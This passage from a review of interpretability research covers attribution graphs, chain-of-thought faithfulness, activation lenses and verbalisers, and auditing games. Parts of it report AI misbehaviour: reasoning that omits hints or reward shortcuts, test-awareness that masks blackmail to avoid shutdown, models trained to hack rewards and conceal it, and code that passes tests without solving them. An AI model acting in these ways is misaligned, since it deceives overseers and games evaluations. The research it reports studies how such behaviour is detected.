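A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Earlier methods could reveal this.

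The missing account of attention matters more when the model has to choose between options. Asked when the Second World War ended and given three dates, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature on the tokens after "(b)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right date. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the rest of the explanation was conjecture. The researchers report that missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

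Graphs also include only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names can switch them off. A made-up answer may therefore depend on an inactive feature. The researchers found such features only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

### Graphs of open models

Several groups have built their own versions. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote an open-source library, Circuit Tracer. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. According to the joint post, the replications confirmed many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, though the models were small and the behaviours less striking. In many other cases, there were too many error nodes to trace the important steps.

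Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the Greater-Than task, for which earlier work had identified important neurons in GPT-2 small. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", Goodfire's CLT found features that favoured later years, without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. But one of the most influential features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11. A feature that favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, ranked 14th of 137. Goodfire found the result less clean than the earlier circuit and suggested that choosing features from a single prompt may be one reason.

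Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested a better-known result from Lindsey and colleagues. They had found that when Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" affected the final word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues took this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes, although they found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

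Jacopin tried similar interventions on seven combinations of small open models and CLTs. In each combination, they worked only at or just before the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word, and never at the line break. The effect was large enough to change the text noticeably in only two combinations. Jacopin couldn't build attribution graphs with these CLTs and chose features by the words they promote, so the search might have missed features that hold a plan. Another experiment avoided this problem by replacing the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that these models don't store much of a plan at the line break, but it doesn't contradict the result for Haiku, which is far larger. Jacopin also cites work from 2026 that reproduced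 rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argued that planning emerges with scale.

The choice of transcoder made a large difference. For the same rhyme, the best intervention made the target word 33,860 times as likely with one CLT for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.4 times as likely with another. Jacopin attributes such differences to the transcoder rather than the model. But the choice of feature may explain part of the gap, since changing only the injected feature in one combination raised the effect from 3.5 times to 33,860 times.

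Training a CLT also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes, according to the joint post, though researchers can use small temporary stores instead. Per-layer transcoders need less memory but did somewhat worse. The post also describes training transcoders directly to match the original model's output. The outputs became more similar, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the output more closely didn't make the graph more complete.

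### Work since then

Researchers have begun to trace the attention patterns that attribution graphs hold fixed. Attention from one word to another depends on pairs of features, one from each word. If each word has 100 active features, a single attention head has 10,000 possible pairs. Neuronpedia (2026) offers a tool that traces these pairs and uses Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a chess model. Every replacement layer explained more than 60% of the variance in the original layer's output, but the attention replacements did less well in the middle layers. Replacing attention makes more of the computation visible but adds another source of error.

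Other researchers question whether transcoders are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a tracing method on them. Because neurons are part of the model itself, this method doesn't need an imitation of the MLP blocks or error nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed considerably worse than transcoders, but they had used a simple cut-off that discarded weakly active neurons.

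*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits up the model's parameters instead of its activations. Its method, VPD, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders on all three measures of sparsity. Part of this lead may come from training, because VPD was trained to match the model's final output and the transcoders were trained to match each layer. The paper also proposes testing any replacement by running each layer on the original model's activations and then on activations that contain errors from replacing earlier layers. A faithful replacement should perform about equally well on both.

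Long answers remain a problem because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can usually understand a successful graph in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, a 5,000-token answer would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features. The paper tested this on only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignores where features occur and how they influence one another.

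A graph can also start from something broader than the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces influences back from a concept that a probe detects, which could suit behaviour that no single word reveals. For models that write long chains of thought, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows only how the computation differs from that of the base model, the version before reasoning training. This simplifies the graph but leaves the base model's contribution unexplained, and each graph still starts from the scores for a single next token.

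## Can a model's reasons be read in plain language?

An attribution graph explains one token and takes an expert an hour or more to read. Plain-language explanations would be easier to use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, people can ask a model about its own state, and researchers can train tools that turn activations into words. All three methods produce text that is fluent whether or not it is true, so researchers need ways to check it against what the model did.

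### Reasoning written before the answer

To test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced an answer, researchers plant an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor chose C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

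Suppose a model switches its answer on 50 of 400 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, or 24%. Because models pick tokens partly at random, some switches would have happened without the hint. If 5 of them would have, the fairer figure is 12 out of 45, or 27%.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* ran this test with six kinds of hint and adjusted for answers that switched by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a planted shortcut to a high score. The model learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but on most of the tasks its chain of thought mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

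A chain of thought can therefore leave out a decisive influence. The experiments are weaker evidence about the steps a model does write down, because a model can follow a simple hint without written working but may need it for a long calculation.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a line of code to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) implying that even numbers earned a reward. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was sensitive to the prompt's wording. The response in their printed example is just the number 42, and leaving the reward out of such a short answer is weaker evidence of the problem than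 leaving it out of a long chain of thought.

### Asking the model about its own state

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, which didn't match its attribution graph, is a reason to be wary of asking models to explain themselves. To test self-reports properly, researchers need to know what is in the activations, and they can make sure of this by putting it there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used roughly this procedure:

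1. Record the model's activations on a prompt about one concept, such as lightning, and subtract the average for other concepts. The difference is a direction that stands for lightning.
2. Tell the model that researchers may have inserted a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the direction to the activations during the run.
4. Repeat the question with nothing added, to count false alarms.

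When a concept was inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 control runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, if one run in 100 contained an inserted concept, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about 15 to 1.

Researchers disagree about what such results show. Adding a direction for lightning makes the word "lightning" more likely, so naming the concept proves little by itself. The model also reported an insertion before it had written the word, which is stronger evidence because it couldn't have inferred the insertion from its own text. Lindsey tested whether a large disturbance makes the model more likely to say yes to anything, using unrelated questions whose right answer was no, and found no such effect. But noticing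 a disturbance is a much narrower ability than knowing the reasons for an ordinary answer.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined which activations these reports depend on. In their version of the test, they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. With nothing inserted, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they inserted a concept while the model read the question, it named that concept in most runs. Disabling a selected 1% of attention heads in the middle layers cut the rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the word the model names depends on its activations. The test doesn't show whether the model can tell that something was inserted, because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves.

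### From an activation to a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues found these activations with a lens, a tool that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The oldest is the logit lens. A model normally converts the residual stream into word scores only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

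logit lens: softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

Here h is the activation, norm is the usual rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that produces a score for each token. The method relies on the earlier layer representing words in the same directions as the last one. This is roughly true near the end of a model but less so in earlier layers.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a correction for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

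J-lens: softmax(W_U · norm(J h)).

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at position t would change the final residual stream at position t′, which can be t or any later position. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. A derivative from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how it was using that word in that prompt.

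For example, suppose activations have two entries, and in the final stream the first is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". An earlier activation h is (0.5, 2), so the logit lens ranks "eight" first. If the layers in between swap the two entries on average, J h is (2, 0.5), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final output. On problems with an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step, because it learns what usually follows from an activation, including results that later layers have not yet computed.

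### The workspace paper

A J-lens reading shows which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the activations the lens picks out form a small "workspace", which the model can report on, fill when instructed and use in reasoning, and that most processing happens outside it. They borrow the term from global workspace theory, an account of which information in the human brain is available for thought and speech. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

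Their main evidence comes from interventions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal. The word "spider" appeared in the readings from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant". If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and changes nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

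Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" swap had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether swapping directions outside the workspace would change answers as often. They derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers blocked its effect on the workspace in later layers.

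Other experiments show that the lens is easy to misread, because a word can appear in its readings without affecting the task at hand. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readings in all three cases.

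Readings can also omit information the model is using. In a passage with lines of even width, the model broke its own line at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length. No numbers appeared in the readings until the researchers asked about the length. A word's absence from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using that information.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions was almost unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that the model relied partly on the written steps to reach its answers.

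Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists words without showing how they are related, and some lists make no sense. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will use the workspace, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

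### Outside responses to the workspace paper

Anthropic asked for an outside assessment, published as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. The reviewer found the evidence for stored intermediate steps strong, especially the swaps, and a small team reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The team averaged over only 25 prompts, but tests in Anthropic's paper suggest that 10 work almost as well as 1,000. On some questions, though, swapping the answer in Qwen worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the model may have combined a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" without first identifying France.

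The reviewer thinks the lens only approximates the model's real working memory and will miss some concepts and get others wrong. The reviewer therefore considers it clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them. The reviewer also argues that models write intermediate results in their chains of thought because hard tasks need more steps than one pass allows. As models do more in a single pass, the text may reveal less.

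A reader who commented on the review had tested the lens on an open model that followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a method that only weighs how often words occur. The difference of 0.056 was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe several close similarities between the model's workspace and the human one. The lens can be useful even if this comparison is wrong.

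### From an activation to sentences

A list such as "spider, legs, eight" leaves the reader to guess how the words fit together. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations, writes sentences instead. LatentQA, one of the earlier methods, trains it on questions with known answers:

1. Give the model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum paradoxes, and let it hold a conversation.
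2. Save activations from the conversation.
3. Give an activation to a second language model, along with a question about the assistant's behaviour.
4. Train the second model to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

Researchers can train such a verbaliser only on cases where they already know what the activations should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question put to their own versions of the verbaliser changed scores by up to 10%. The verbaliser can also build a false explanation from the question.

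Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

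The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

The finished verbalisers scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average activation would score 0 and reproducing every activation exactly would score 1. Before this training, the researchers taught both copies to work with Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions became gibberish while the score kept rising.

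### A reading or a guess?

A description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. If the verbaliser wrote "cats" whenever the text was about dogs, the reconstructor could learn this code and reproduce the activations perfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They compare it to the problem with chains of thought, where people also treat text that accompanies a process as a report on it.

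*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested the objection on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one verbaliser in the usual way and prepared another with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged each verbaliser's claims against the text.

| | Usual preparation | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after preparation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
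| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after preparation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second verbaliser reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even its false descriptions usually quoted the latest word correctly. A verbaliser prepared with only the part of the description about that word reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. In another test, Claude added the statement that Carthage must be destroyed to every description. Full training removed the statement within 100 steps, which shows that training removes material that doesn't help reconstruction.

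Larger verbalisers are more accurate. The one for Opus 4.6 explained less variance (0.61), but 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens, and they recommend looking for repeated themes. They could check only claims about the text this way, because nobody knows the correct answers for claims about the model's reasoning.

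A verbaliser's description may be a guess even when it is true. The verbaliser isn't given the prompt, but it could infer roughly what the prompt said from the activation, then write what a reader would expect a model to make of it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that earlier benchmarks didn't rule this out, since methods could succeed on them without access to the model's activations. In controlled tests, descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than that of the model it was describing.

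*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers built for the models as they were before this training named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied it from the text, though they might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

Interventions offer a more direct check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Opus 4.6's activation partway through a couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. The edit contained the word they wanted the model to say, so it might only have made that word more likely. In the odd-number test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description of the activation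 at the end of the reward code. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not specify odd or even numbers.

They also asked whether verbalisers can detect when a model represents its situation as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe each one, and counted the response as test-aware if any description indicated that the model saw its situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware by this measure, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

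These comparisons don't rule out guessing, because tests and ordinary requests differ in their wording, and so do the original and rewritten prompts. In another control, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the activations by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested. The rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried, so the verbaliser was responding to the activations. But because the researchers had altered the activations, the result doesn't show that an unaltered model's activations amount to a belief that it is being tested.

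### Readings that went beyond the visible text

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. This is the strongest published case because the descriptions matched what the model later did and led the researchers to a cause they could confirm separately.

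In other cases, these methods help explain behaviour after the fact. Opus 4.6 reported the correct result of a sum, 491, without mentioning that its calculation tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. Opus 4.5 ignored alarming search results that an auditor had made up. While the model was reading them, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that it ignored the results because it suspected they were fake. The reviewer of the workspace paper had not thought of this explanation and was impressed that the lens could point to it.

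The J-lens also showed signs of a hidden aim in a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own grading system. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in the readings even on prompts such as a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared in J-lens readings of a comparison model without this training, or in logit lens readings of the trained model. A verbaliser could identify the same kind of aim, and its descriptions sometimes included the name of the invented study that the model had learned it from. But that verbaliser began as a copy of the trained model, so its descriptions may have reflected what it had already learned about the study as well as the activation.

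Removing words from the workspace can also expose behaviour that a test would otherwise miss. In a scenario where an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", mentions of a test fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The reviewer accepts that some of the effect is probably real but points out that the intervention may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing those words, which would change its later reasoning.

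The written text can also reveal more than the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a blackmail test on Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested in its chain of thought more often than the verbaliser detected it. This was partly because they sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the model's written remarks about a test, any mention of one was missing from the verbaliser's descriptions.

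## Do internal explanations beat simpler methods?

Researchers can rarely compare an explanation with a model's true mechanism, but they can check whether it is useful. If looking inside a model helps someone detect, predict or change its behaviour, the explanation is probably at least partly right. But usefulness is weak evidence unless simpler methods do worse. If a tool that uses a model's features catches 90% of harmful requests, and another language model catches 95% by reading only the requests, researchers don't need the features for that task.

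The cheaper method is called a baseline, and the right one depends on the job.

| Job | Cheap alternatives |
|---|---|
| Detect a harmful request | Ask a language model to judge the text, or train a linear probe |
| Change how a model behaves | Rewrite the prompt, or fine-tune the model |
| Find a hidden aim | Question the model, read its chain of thought, or search its training data |

A linear probe reads activations, so it needs white-box access. It still counts as a simple alternative because it only takes a weighted sum of activations, with learned weights, and does not explain how the model reached its answer. In a fair comparison, researchers give the baseline the same data and as much tuning as the new method, and choose the settings for both before looking at the test results.

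### Detecting concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence follows from another. They used the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B on the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a simple classifier on those features. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

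They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. The researchers avoided this by imitating a practitioner who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data and only then sees its test score. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options raised that score. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.01 lower than the ordinary probe's.

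With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn noise. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and wrong labels on up to half the training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, ordinary probes generally did better.

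One of those eight tasks shows how a feature with a good label can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

These results conflicted with an earlier Anthropic study, which found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used a single dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, so a probe could use information from early in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest values on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The earlier study had also taken the highest value of each raw activation entry for its baseline, which works poorly because single entries usually have no meaning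 on their own.

They therefore built a better baseline that also reads every token:

score = Σ_t w_t (x_t · v), where w_t = softmax_t(x_t · q).

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and q and v are lists of numbers learned in training. q sets how much each token counts, and v sets what the probe detects. Suppose a text has two tokens, with x · q equal to 2 and 0 and x · v equal to 3 and −1. The tokens get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the score is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 1 = 2.52. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the alternative.

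SAEs helped the researchers notice problems in their data. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. An ordinary probe flagged many of the same sentences, so the discovery did not require an SAE. The feature did considerably better than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

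Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing is only a stand-in for general usefulness, and that even a perfect list of the model's own features might give a probe only a small advantage. They also tested eight types of SAE from 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They hypothesized that a probe using a few SAE features would work better on new kinds of prompts than an ordinary probe, which has more freedom to learn accidental patterns.

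They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, such as a role-play instruction. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as a word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data, including a request to repeat the text in capitals.

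The ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

One reason is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction that seems adequate on ordinary data can therefore leave out information needed for monitoring in new situations.

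The baseline scored 0.999, so this test could have shown that SAEs were as good but could hardly have shown that they were better. The researchers had also used SAE features to clean the data before training either kind of probe. One feature seemed to detect question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to detect questions and done worse on new data.

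Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original reasoning, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. If it isn't, even an ideal SAE would not isolate it. They did not think their own result was enough to change course, but together with negative results from other groups, it persuaded them to give SAE research a lower priority. A later essay from the team mentions one exception, in which other researchers found SAEs better than ordinary methods at detecting personal information, although ordinary methods still did better on English text.

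### Changing what a model does

An alternative to steering a model through its activations is to put the instruction in the prompt. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared the two on Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting beat every other method at steering, and fine-tuning came second. AxBench also tested concept detection, where simple methods that read activations did best. One of them, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

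SAEs steered poorly on AxBench compared with these simple methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes part of that result. It reports that SAEs match LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, if researchers choose and label the features properly. The original scores may reflect badly chosen features as well as a weakness of SAEs. But careful selection takes extra work, and matching LoRA doesn't show that SAEs steer better than prompting.

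Prompting also has an advantage in any test where the model will follow instructions. Steering is more likely to be worth the effort where instructions don't work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives an example from Anthropic's safety testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of runs on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The usual alternatives were weak because it is hard to write tests realistic enough to fool such a model.

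The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it. Nanda's team count this as a success for working with a model's internals but not for explaining them, because the researchers understood little of what was happening in Sonnet. The direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misconduct instead of revealing it. The team think this unlikely, but they report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, so the effect depends on the direction chosen.

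### Searching for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and another group tries to identify it. This tests whether the tools can help researchers find something they did not already know to look for, which probing and steering tests do not measure.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. This is good evidence that a motivated team can uncover a planted aim, but it doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. The players had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the aim, and Nanda's team writes in its essay that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" of that data. Someone who suspects a real model has a hidden aim may have no such documents to search.

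Human games are also hard to repeat, because players who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the stricter one explicitly penalised confessions.

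The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target and could use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It repeated this task 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | No | 30.9% |
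| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with inputs from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with inputs from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with inputs from a helper model | No | 58.0% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Much of their success came from the helper model, which generated varied inputs, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. Without a helper, the same techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

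White-box tools helped on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had less strict training against confessing. The five white-box tools averaged 46.9% there, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On targets with the stricter training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. On the hardest targets, no tool, white-box or otherwise, beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

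SAEs clearly helped in one case. The agent discovered that a target had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 when it could see SAE features about regulation and government. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same target, and activation oracles, which are verbalisers that answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14. Another target gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

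A tool can also find the right evidence and still not help. One target wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

The tools Sheshadri and colleagues compared differed in more than black-box versus white-box access. The agent could give the helper model a hint about what to try next, whereas the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools used a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. A white-box tool that let the agent follow up a suspicion might do better. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the features.

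How researchers plant a behaviour matters even more. Asking the target to continue raw text succeeded in over 80% of runs on targets trained on documents, presumably because those targets had learned to produce similar text. Gains on targets trained on conversations were modest, and largely disappeared under the stricter training. Narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they would on a behaviour that had developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar measure, how much better an agent does with a tool than without it, and warns that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

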